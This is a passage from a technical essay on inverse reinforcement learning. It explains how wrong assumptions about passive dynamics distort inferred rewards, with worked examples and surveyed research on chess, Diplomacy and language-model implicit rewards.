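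The last term in the formula spreads part of the error to neighbouring places. Let m be 3 at a town square and 1 everywhere else, and suppose that nobody drifts from the square straight back into it. The square's inferred cost is then too high by ln 3 = 1.10 nats. On a street from which people drift into the square with probability 0.2, E_p[m] is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the street's inferred cost is too low by ln 1.4 = 0.34 nats. The street's inferred cost-to-go hasn't changed, but the part that comes from later places is now higher, so the street's own cost must be lower. If a street's inferred cost is unexpectedly low and the neighbouring square's is unexpectedly high, a single mistake in p̂ may explain both.

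The formula also limits the size of the errors. If the largest value of m is k times the smallest, no non-terminal cost is off by more than ln k, and neither is the difference between any two terminal costs. Over a whole route, though, the errors can add up. Apart from a term that depends only on the starting point, the error in a route's total cost is the logarithm of the ratio of its assumed passive probability to its true one. For example, a habitual route might have ten corners, on a map where routes fork and never rejoin. The walker's default probability of taking the usual turning at each corner is 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.5. The inferred cost of the route is then too low by 10 ln(0.9/0.5) = 5.88 nats. The inferred cost of leaving it at the first corner is too high by ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 nats, so the usual route looks 7.49 nats better by comparison than it is.

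Because the errors depend on ratios, rare moves need special care. Setting a passive probability to 0.01 when the true value is 0.001 shifts the inferred cost-to-go by about ln 10 = 2.3 nats. The shift is only 0.41 nats for a value of 0.5 instead of 0.4, although the probability error is eleven times as large.

Errors in the dynamics have a different effect when the dynamics describe chance events that the demonstrator cannot influence. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound for games with several agents in which each next state contributes the product of its value, the error in its probability, and the discount factor. For a next state worth 3 units, confusing a probability of 0.001 with 0.01 contributes at most 0.027. The bound guarantees that some reward compatible with the estimated dynamics lies close to the true reward, but not that the analyst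 will pick that one.

The same kind of error arises with continuous actions, such as the commands to a robot arm. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards for demonstrators who incur a KL cost for departing from a reference policy μ. The method estimates the slope of ln π with respect to the action and subtracts the slope of ln μ. The difference is the slope of the action's long-run value, divided by the temperature. For μ, the paper suggests a simple distribution that makes the slope of ln μ easy to calculate, such as a uniform distribution over the allowed actions or a Gaussian.

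Uniform and Gaussian passive dynamics lead to different inferred rewards. The log density of a Gaussian centred on zero with width s falls by a²/(2s²) between zero and a, while that of a uniform distribution stays flat. Switching from the uniform reference to the Gaussian therefore adds a²/(2s²) to the inferred value of action a relative to action zero, in units of the temperature. An action two widths from zero gains 2 units, because large actions are unlikely under the Gaussian and the model explains them by a higher reward.

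### When no costs fit

With other errors in p̂, no choice of costs makes the model fit the walker's behavior. In the earlier example, junctions x and y both lead to a and b, with p(a|x) = 0.8 and p(a|y) = 0.2. This time the walker is indifferent between a and b, so she follows the passive dynamics and goes to a on 80% of walks from x and 20% of walks from y. The analyst assumes that p is uniform, so whatever the costs, the model predicts that she goes to a on the same share of walks from x as from y.

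OptV matches only the total arrivals, so its answer depends on how many of the recorded walks began at each junction.

| Walks starting at x | Walks ending at a | Inferred preference for a |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 25% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

Equal sampling happens to give the right answer, but if the observer spends more time at x, the walker seems to prefer a. With 10,000 walks, three quarters of them from x, the usual 95% confidence interval for her preference would run from 0.58 to 0.66 nats, although the true value is zero. Collecting more walks in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

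Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) explain in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when no reward can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, maximum likelihood tends towards the reward whose predicted trajectories have the smallest KL divergence from the demonstrator's. This divergence is averaged over the demonstrator's own trajectories, so places she visits often count for more. In the example, the predicted share s minimises 0.75 KL(0.8‖s) + 0.25 KL(0.2‖s), which gives s = 0.65. Two people with identical costs and defaults could therefore seem to have different preferences because one lives nearer to x.

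Switching to another standard method doesn't help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with unlimited data, maximum likelihood has the same solutions as the min-max approach behind maximum causal entropy and several imitation methods. They also prove that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the min-max estimate's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, even when the model is wrong. But they measure that error from the best-fitting reward, which gives this walker a preference of 0.62 nats that she doesn't have.

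A more flexible model can make matters worse by hiding the misfit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where the demonstrator's choices come from a different decision process, from statistical misspecification, where the analyst's family of functions cannot represent the right answer. Under behavioural misspecification, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but it need not be the demonstrator's. Suppose the analyst lets costs depend on the move as well as the destination. The model then fits the walks perfectly if a costs 1.39 nats less than b from x and 1.39 nats more from y. This removes the statistical misspecification and the only sign that p̂ was wrong, and the analyst now has two preferences to explain instead of none.

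### Predicting behaviour after a change

If the inferred costs compensate for an error in the passive dynamics, the error starts to affect predictions when the environment changes. The table compares the three analysts from the start of this section. Only the first has the right passive dynamics. Each predicts what the walker will do if going to the shop costs an extra 1 nat, and what she will do if someone levels the path so that the passive dynamics become even.

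| Assumed p(park) | Inferred preference for the shop | Predicted share to the shop with the extra cost | Predicted share to the shop on the level path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 27% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 27% | 50% |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 27% | 20% |

All three analysts are right about the extra cost, because a known change in costs has the same effect under every reweighting. On the level path, the walker goes to the shop 80% of the time. The second analyst, who thought the path was level all along, expects no change, while the third expects the walker to start avoiding the shop.

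If a machine chose for the walker using one analyst's costs, her extra cost would again be the KL divergence of the machine's choices from her optimal ones. On the level path, this is 0.22 nats per walk with the second analyst's costs and 0.83 with the third's.

In this example, knowing how the change affected the passive odds would have been enough to predict the walker's new behaviour. Levelling the path divided the odds of drifting to the park by four. Dividing the walker's observed odds of 1 by four gives an 80% chance of choosing the shop, whatever p was originally. This shortcut generally fails on longer journeys, because the change also affects the costs-to-go further along, which depend on p.

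In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for agents that prefer varied actions. A reward inferred in one environment works in another only if behaviour in both depends on much the same aspects of the reward. Their main results assume that the demonstrator is optimal and that the analyst knows the temperature. If these assumptions fail, they find an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum. An analyst who knew the walker's true costs but assumed an even default would judge her original 50–50 choices to be 0.22 nats short of optimal, although in the model they are optimal given her actual default.

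A machine that acts on inferred costs needs passive dynamics again to plan, and if those dynamics are wrong, it can behave poorly even when the costs are correct. Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Robustness of linearly solvable Markov games employing inaccurate dynamics model*, measured this in a grid world where the shortest route crosses a narrow bridge. Falling off costs 200, an ordinary step costs 1, and a north wind sometimes blows the agent down instead of in the direction it chose. An LMDP controller was optimal in still air, but its total cost rose rapidly as the wind strengthened.

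The LMDP controller still preferred the bridge when it planned for a wind that strikes on 10% of moves. Kinjo and colleagues say that the wind leaves the passive dynamics unchanged when these come from a uniformly random choice of direction. That doesn't match their description of the wind, under which a random mover would go down with probability 0.325 instead of 0.25. A better explanation is their other observation, that the LMDP solution gave the preferred next state a probability close to 1, which no action could achieve in the wind. The controller took the risky route because, under the model, it could prevent accidents, much as the LMDP gambler could improve the odds of a lottery ticket.

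Kinjo and colleagues tried other members of the Rényi family, which give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the grid world, the most cautious setting did somewhat worse in still air but much better in the wind. In a second task, controllers designed for a 1 kg pole had to swing up poles of up to 2.5 kg. The LMDP controller's performance worsened quickly as the mass increased, and an intermediate setting of 0.75 was the most robust.

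### Worst cases and typical cases

General results on wrong models of demonstrators range from alarming to reassuring, largely because they address different questions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) require a guarantee that holds whatever the true reward is. The weaker version requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger version requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

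Maximum causal entropy, which amounts to a KL cost with an even default, meets the stronger standard only if the analyst's sole mistake about the demonstrator is the weight on entropy, so it fails when the default is uneven. Boltzmann rationality makes an action more likely the higher its long-run value. It meets the weaker standard for any demonstrator who takes each action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often. But a strong default can make the best action less frequent than a worse one. If the walker drifted towards the park with probability 0.9, she would go there 69% of the time despite preferring the shop by 1.39 nats.

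Skalse and Abate also showed that the standard models fail the weaker test if the analyst has the wrong transition probabilities. They expected a small error to do little harm, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to it with a measure of distance between rewards, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. They proved that if the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the analyst cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

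One of their examples is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 when the agent tries to go right, so they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. An analyst who thinks the grid isn't slippery can't use the behaviour to tell them apart, even though without slipping the first rewards going right and the second punishes it.

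This example needs a reward that depends on the direction of the move, but LMDP costs depend only on the state. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove such examples. When an error in an LMDP's assumed passive dynamics leaves the fit perfect, the earlier bound of ln k guarantees that the inferred costs approach the true costs as the assumed odds approach the true ones. Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out such a guarantee in general.

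A small error can still reverse a weak preference. Suppose the passive dynamics are even and someone prefers the shop by 0.05 nats. An analyst who assumes p(park) = 0.48 will infer that they prefer the park by 0.03 nats. This error of 0.08 nats puts the true and inferred rewards at the maximum distance of 1. The 2024 paper uses the same idea to prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is robust to small changes in observed behaviour. Requiring a minimum reward size doesn't help in general, because adding terms that have no effect on behaviour can make a tiny reward large enough. The LMDP doesn't allow such terms, so small errors in p̂ can't reverse strong preferences.

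Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that for any recorded set of continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost as the analyst assumes in every state, but whose reward parameters are very far from the inferred ones. The construction changes the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice.

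Strong log-concavity limits the error in the inferred reward parameters. It requires the log probability of every action to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the parameters change. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's real behaviour and what the assumed model predicts for her true reward, so a more accurate model lowers this bound. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it typically holds.

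We can check the theorem's bound for the walker. Suppose the analyst assumes even passive dynamics and knows that the difference in cost between the park and the shop is between −2 and 2 nats. Then c is 0.032, the KL divergence is 0.22, and the theorem allows an error of up to 3.75 nats. The actual error is 1.39 nats, and no answer in the permitted range could be off by more than 3.39, so the bound is correct but useless here. It is even weaker for people who nearly always make the same choice, because their log probabilities hardly curve.

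Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence when demonstrators have mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. The divergence is at most the largest error in those beliefs times 2|A|R/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. With five actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In three grid worlds, demonstrators underestimated a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the KL divergence. Ten people then played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their model from near-optimal flying towards a copy of how these people flew, the error in the pad's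 inferred position fell.

Each of these tests had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. An LMDP with a free cost for every state can fit the data despite many more mistakes, so its costs could be badly wrong even when the fit is perfect and the KL divergence shows no sign of a problem. The shift towards a copy of the players also guaranteed that the model would eventually be right.

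*Human irrationality* (2021) compared how much people's irrationality harms inference with how much ignoring it does. In random decision problems and a driving task, when the analyst knew which kind of irrationality applied, the differences between kinds affected inference much less than wrongly assuming ordinary Boltzmann rationality did. In one example, a person who looks only four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. An analyst who assumes foresight infers that the distant reward isn't much better. An analyst who leaves a habit out of the passive dynamics p makes the same kind of mistake.

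Asking people what they prefer doesn't entirely avoid the problem. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), people compare pairs of trajectories, and the analyst describes each trajectory using an estimate of the system's state. Errors in the dynamics model distort these descriptions, which adds a term to the reward error on top of the usual sampling error.

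### Checking how much depends on p

A simple check is to refit the costs under several plausible passive dynamics and report the range. Dvijotham and Todorov's OptV method is fast enough to make this practical. If the analyst is confident only that the walker's drift towards the park is between 0.6 and 0.9, the walker's inferred preference for the shop is between 0.41 and 2.20 nats. The shop is preferred throughout this range, although the strength of the preference is uncertain.

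An analyst can also work out how wrong p̂ would have to be to reverse a conclusion. For a single choice, the inferred preference changes sign where p̂ equals the observed frequency. The commuter who takes the main road on 60% of mornings seems to like it if the default is below 60% and to dislike it if the default is above 60%. An analyst who can't rule out a habit strong enough to put the default above 60% shouldn't claim to know which is true. Reversing a preference of d nats requires an error of a factor of exp(d) in the passive odds. That factor is 4 for the walker's 1.39 nats, but only 1.5 for the 0.41 nats that an even default implies for the commuter. If two places can only be compared through a chain of n choices, and the passive odds at each could be off by a factor of k, the inferred difference between the places is uncertain by up to n ln k in either direction.

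Errors in p̂ that the costs can't compensate for show up when the analyst refits the model to different parts of the data. Walks from x alone make the indifferent walker seem to prefer a by 1.39 nats, and walks from y alone make her seem to prefer b by the same amount. Giving the two junctions equal weight moves the combined estimate from 0.62 to zero. If the model were right, these choices would change the estimate only through sampling error. When they change it by more, either p̂ is wrong or people at the two junctions want different things.

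An analyst can detect errors that the costs absorb by applying the method to people who have no reason to prefer one place to another, such as volunteers asked to wander without a destination. The inferred costs of the two destinations should be equal. If the volunteers go to the park 80% of the time and the analyst assumes even passive dynamics, the inferred costs will show a false preference of 1.39 nats for the park. Subtracting this from the walker's apparent indifference gives the correct answer, a preference of 1.39 nats for the shop. The correction assumes that the volunteers have the same passive dynamics as the walker and are indifferent between the destinations when asked to wander.

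Without such volunteers, the analyst can simulate demonstrators with known costs, using one plausible p to generate their behaviour and another to fit it. This shows which conclusions about that particular map would hold even if the assumed p were wrong, though it can't show which p is right.

The most demanding test is to change the environment and predict what happens. On the level path, the three analysts predict that the walker will go to the shop 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, so 20 new walks would usually be enough to tell their predictions apart. If she were indifferent, the chance of seeing 16 or more trips to the shop in those 20 walks would be 0.6%.

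Not every change is so informative, and Villin and colleagues offer a way to choose which environment to use. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment. It then picks the one where behaviour is most sensitive to aspects of the reward that the existing data leave uncertain. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives did to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The approach suits a robotics laboratory, where researchers can easily change an object's weight or friction. City planners can't rearrange streets to find out what pedestrians want, but they can record what pedestrians do before and after roadworks. As with the walker's diversion, the analyst still has to know how the change affected the passive dynamics.

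## Policies learned from human data as passive dynamics in games and language models

Some demonstrators belong to populations with millions of records. The chess platform Lichess publishes its players' games every month, and language models learn from text by a vast number of writers. A neural network trained on such records can estimate what people usually do in almost any situation, including ones nobody has recorded. An analyst can use this imitation policy as the passive dynamics p and treat a particular person's or group's departures from it as evidence of what they want. One of the commuter's five baselines, the average of other cyclists, applied the same idea on a smaller scale.

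### Chess and Go

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used imitation policies to predict people's moves in several games. In their basic model, a player picks the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π‖p),

where Q(a) is the expected result of the game after move a. The best policy is proportional to p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). It reweights the usual moves just as an LMDP agent would, with −Q/λ as the cost-to-go, and a large λ keeps it close to p.

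Jacob and colleagues calculated Q with a search program that looked ahead and used a network's predictions of who would win, rather than inferring Q from behaviour. Their experiments therefore test the forward version of the model, that is, whether shifting the usual move probabilities towards moves more likely to win predicts real players better than the usual probabilities alone.

For chess, the imitation policies came from Maia, a set of networks each trained on about 10 million Lichess games between players of similar rating. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each method's top choice matched the player's move.

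| Players | Imitation alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull towards p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search improved the predictions slightly in all four cases. When the pull towards p was too weak, the predictions were worse than with no search. Go programs that learned by reinforcement learning, with nothing keeping them close to human play, matched only 35–43% of the professionals' moves. For chess players rated about 1900, the gain from search rose from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to 2.2 in the slowest games, as one would expect if people calculate more when they have time.

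Search also lowered these players' average −ln(probability of the move played) from 1.440 to 1.418. If the players actually followed the adjusted policy, their average control cost would be only 0.022 nats per move.

These results are good evidence that people lean away from the usual moves towards ones with better prospects, but much weaker evidence that they incur a KL cost for doing so. The tree search in the chess and Go experiments approximates a penalty with the divergence reversed, KL(p‖π). Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty wasn't critical for their purposes, but it is critical for inferring costs. If a player picks one of two equally usual moves 99% of the time, the inferred preference for that move is 4.60λ under KL(π‖p) and 49.5λ under KL(p‖π).

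### Skill that looks like a preference

A chess player's moves can differ from the average because of skill rather than unusual goals. Nearly all players want to win, but strong players are better at finding winning moves.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) starts from Maia-3, a newer imitation model, and adds an adjustment δ(a) to the log of the model's probability p(a) for each of the 16 most likely moves. The prediction is then proportional to p(a) exp(δ(a)), so −δ replaces the cost-to-go. A second network calculates the adjustments, partly from a chess engine's evaluation of each move. In blitz (fast) games by players rated above 3000, the adjustments raised prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

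A version without the engine's evaluations fitted the moves of players above 2800 only about 0.5% better than Maia-3, so most of the improvement came from the evaluations. The evaluations helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the player avoided. One explanation is that elite players saw why the usual move fails. This is simpler than the conclusion an LMDP analyst would draw, that elite players care more about winning or have a lower control cost for departing from the usual moves.

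Carlson's results for Go suggest the same. Engine evaluations improved the fit for professionals by about 2% but did not improve it for amateurs, although amateurs presumably also want to win. The chess results are harder to compare across ratings. The gain was below 1% for players rated 2500–2800, but most of their positions came from blitz games, for which the model had no engine evaluations.

A better imitation policy can also account for behavior that an analyst would otherwise attribute to purpose. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of moves in a standard test without any search. An earlier model predicted 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it. Maia-3's inputs include both players' ratings and the previous seven positions, so its p is already adapted to the kind of player and the course of the game. In the limit, a network that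 knew everything about a player would lead back to the zero-cost solution.

For individual players, departures are small and hard to measure. A player rarely meets the same position twice after the opening, so π cannot be estimated by counting moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that one attempt to adapt a population model to individuals raised average accuracy by only 0.5%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that a player won't always make the same move in the same position, so no method can get close to 100% accuracy. Carlson describes each player's style with 32 numbers. This improved the fit by 1.39% for players rated 1000–1250 but by only 0.28% for those rated 2250–2500, perhaps because weaker players choose from a wider range of moves. The 32 numbers could equally capture tastes, such as a fondness for attacking, or recurring mistakes.

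### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and reveal their orders at the same time. Success usually depends on cooperation, so a good player has to anticipate what the others will do. In a version where players can't send messages, Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty KL(π‖p) directly, with an imitation policy as p.

With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, so accounting for people's goals did not improve on predictions based on what they usually do. It did make the agent stronger. Against six copies of the imitation policy, the agent scored 21.1%, where an equal share would be 14.3%. With λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for a similar agent with no penalty, and it predicted people better than that agent did. Two agents that had learned mainly by playing against themselves predicted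 only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001 describe very different players. Suppose one set of orders has an expected score 0.05 higher than the alternatives. With λ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of choosing those orders, relative to p, by 1.65. With λ = 0.001, the factor is exp(50), and p matters only when the options are almost equally good. An analyst who saw the same departure from p would infer a difference in expected score 100 times as large with λ = 0.1 as with λ = 0.001.

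Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022) replaced the single λ with a distribution, which they interpret as a population of player types. In their main search settings, λ takes the values 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. Their agents entered a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people who did not know which player was the agent. Two versions of the agent finished first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. An agent trained only to exploit the imitation policy came sixth with 23%, and one trained without human data came 32nd with 13%.

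The standard errors are about four percentage points, so the order at the top is uncertain, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the tournament and their tests on recorded games are good evidence that staying close to human play helps an agent work with people. They are weaker evidence about people's own control costs. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the range of λ because it made the agents perform well and did not estimate it from individual players. Following human conventions would also help an agent cooperate even if people found it effortless to break them.

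### The reward implied by a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as a decision problem in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. Each new token determines the next state, so the LMDP's premise of direct control holds exactly. The passive dynamics p come from a reference model, often a base model trained to predict large amounts of human text. The controlled dynamics π come from a tuned model, trained further on demonstrations or feedback.

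Suppose the tuned model is an optimal LMDP agent. Combining the formulas for π and z from the first section gives, for each token,

ln [ π(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ] = v(x) − q(x) − v(x').

Now add this up over a whole reply y, from the prompt x₀ to the final token. Each intermediate cost-to-go appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The cost-to-go of the finished text is just its own cost. What remains is v(x₀) minus the total cost. Writing R(y) for the total reward, which is minus the total cost, we get

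ln [ π(y|x₀) / p(y|x₀) ] = R(y) − C(x₀), where C(x₀) = ln Σ p(y|x₀) exp(R(y)).

The sum runs over all possible replies, so C is the same for every reply to a given prompt. With a temperature λ, the left-hand side is multiplied by λ, and C becomes λ ln Σ p(y|x₀) exp(R(y)/λ).

Rafailov and colleagues made this relation widely known in 2023 with direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of replies. The method treats λ times the log ratio as the reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the same expression and compares two replies to one prompt, so C cancels. Rafailov and colleagues extended the analysis to single tokens in *From r to Q∗* (2024).

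By the same relation, replacing the reference p₁ with p₂ changes the implied reward of a reply by ln[p₁(y|x₀)/p₂(y|x₀)], apart from a constant for the prompt. Suppose someone asks about a rash, and the only possible replies are a direct answer and a cautious one that recommends seeing a doctor. The tuned model gives the direct answer 60% of the time.

| Reference model | Probability of the direct answer | Reward of direct minus cautious |
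|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| The same model halfway through tuning | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Another company's chatbot | 0.75 | −0.69 |

The tuned model seems to favour directness relative to the base model and caution relative to the other chatbot. Switching the reference changes the result by ln 12 = 2.48 nats, although the tuned model stays the same.

The tuned model's text can't show which reference is right. Each state is the full sequence of tokens so far, so two different texts never lead to the same next state. This leaves no odds ratios for testing p. The support of p doesn't help either, because these models normally give every token a positive probability.

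The same structure weakens Dvijotham and Todorov's uniqueness result even when p is known. Adding 1 nat to the cost of a state and subtracting 1 nat from the cost of every state that can follow it does not change the behaviour. The log ratio therefore determines how the total rewards of replies to the same prompt compare, but not how each total is divided among tokens. *TreeBoN* (2024) describes the same freedom when it says that the token-level ratio remains valid under reward shaping, which moves rewards between steps without changing the best policy.

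### Rewards from demonstrations

Whether p is the right baseline also depends on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is a model that a company tuned with a KL penalty towards a reference, the formula with that reference as p recovers the reward to the extent that training succeeded. A person who writes an example reply faces no such penalty, so using a base model as p assumes that the person would write like the base model if they didn't care about the result.

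In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use the base model as the reference for learning from demonstrations. Earlier imitation methods usually reward entropy, which is equivalent to using a uniform p. Wang and colleagues argue that this works poorly for text because averaging over the whole vocabulary could damage what the base model has learned about language. They show that standard supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the demonstrated text, is a special case of finding an implicit reward relative to the base model.

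In Wang and colleagues' derivation, ln p doesn't depend on π, so the fit to the demonstrations is the same whichever reference the analyst chooses. The choice matters only when the analyst converts the fitted model into rewards. They treat the missing constraint as a practical problem, since nothing in the objective stops the tuned model from moving far from the base model. They compensate with smaller training steps, which raised one model's win rate after a later round of preference training from 15.6% to 21.5%. This result supports their tuning recipe, but it doesn't test whether the implied rewards match what the writers of the demonstrations wanted.

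Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, also derive rewards from supervised fine-tuning, but they use a half-trained version of the same model as the reference. The reward for each token is

ln π(token) − ln p(token),

with π from the fully tuned model and p from the halfway checkpoint. In one example, they changed a correct calculation of overtime pay by replacing a multiplier of 1.2 with 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens barely changed.

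Li and colleagues then trained four models further on these rewards, and GPT-4o compared the results with the original tuned models. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the new model won 60.6% of comparisons on one benchmark and 62.5% on a harder one. Without the reference, these figures fell to 49.8% and 46.4%. Li and colleagues explain that the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so using ln π alone penalises every extra token and favours short replies. A uniform reference would instead favour long replies, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would add ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats per token.

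The best checkpoint was about halfway through tuning. Earlier ones made the rewards too large and noisy, while later ones were too similar to the final model to leave much signal. Li and colleagues accurately call the reward a measure of "incremental competence". The halfway checkpoint has already learned from the demonstrations, so any preference it has picked up is missing from the reward, as in the second row of the rash example. A reference that works well for training can therefore be a poor one for inferring the demonstrators' preferences. The demonstrators here were largely other language models, since the dataset included synthetic answers.

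A more elaborate approach learns the reward and the policy together. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that alternates between adjusting the reward to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own text and training the model to produce text that resembles the demonstrations. The survey argues that a learned reward, unlike plain copying, lets the model depart from the demonstrations in ways that still fit the intent behind them. But the model's own text, which serves as the baseline, changes as the model improves, much like the baseline in Uchibe and Doya's pole-balancing experiment, so it isn't a fixed model of what people do when they are indifferent.

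### When everyone wants the same thing

The main objection to using an imitation policy as p is that it already contains the goals people share. Suppose a chess position has 20 legal moves, and 95% of players recapture after their opponent takes their queen, with the rest split evenly among the other 19 moves. The player under study chooses moves at the same rates. If p is a random legal move, the inferred preference for recapturing over any other move is ln 361 = 5.89 nats. If p is the imitation policy, the inferred preference is zero, and the analyst misses an obvious goal.

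This is the common part of people's costs that pooling demonstrators cannot identify. Using an imitation policy as the passive dynamics assigns all of it to p, so the inferred reward omits it. The omission is harmless as long as the reward is used with p, as in the Diplomacy agents, because p keeps the agent close to sensible behaviour. Using the reward alone is dangerous. Suppose the base model and the tuned model both give a page of gibberish a probability of one in a billion. Its log ratio is zero, the same as for an ordinary reply whose probability tuning left unchanged, so a program that maximised only this reward would be indifferent between the two.

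Defenders of the approach can reply that differences from the average are often what the analyst wants. A chess tutor doesn't need to be told that a pupil likes winning, but would like to know that the pupil avoids exchanging queens more than others do. Similarly, someone personalising a writing assistant doesn't need to learn that the user prefers grammatical sentences.

This reply is convincing for such uses, but an imitation policy represents average behaviour, which isn't the same as average preference. If half the population chooses one of two options 99% of the time and the other half has no preference, that option's average share is 74.5%. An indifferent person then appears to dislike the option by 1.07 nats relative to the imitation policy, but by 2.30 nats relative to the average preference.

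An imitation policy that takes past behaviour into account causes a further problem. Suppose half of all writers choose formal wording 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. At the start of a text, the policy gives formal wording a probability of 0.5, and a formal writer's inferred preference is 2.20 nats. After one formal choice, the writer is more likely to be a formal one, so the policy's probability of formal wording rises to 0.82 and the writer's inferred preference at the next choice falls to 0.68 nats. Over a long text, the inferred preference would approach zero, even though the writer's tastes stayed the same.

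With a base model, it is also unclear whose average p represents. The model has learned from novels, forum arguments and advertisements, so a nurse's replies to patients will differ from its predictions partly because they are replies to patients. Comparing two groups avoids this problem because the shared p cancels, as it did for Ana and Ben. If a hospital tunes the same base model separately on nurses' and doctors' replies, the difference between the two implied rewards could show which group puts more weight on reassurance, provided both groups would write alike if they were indifferent.
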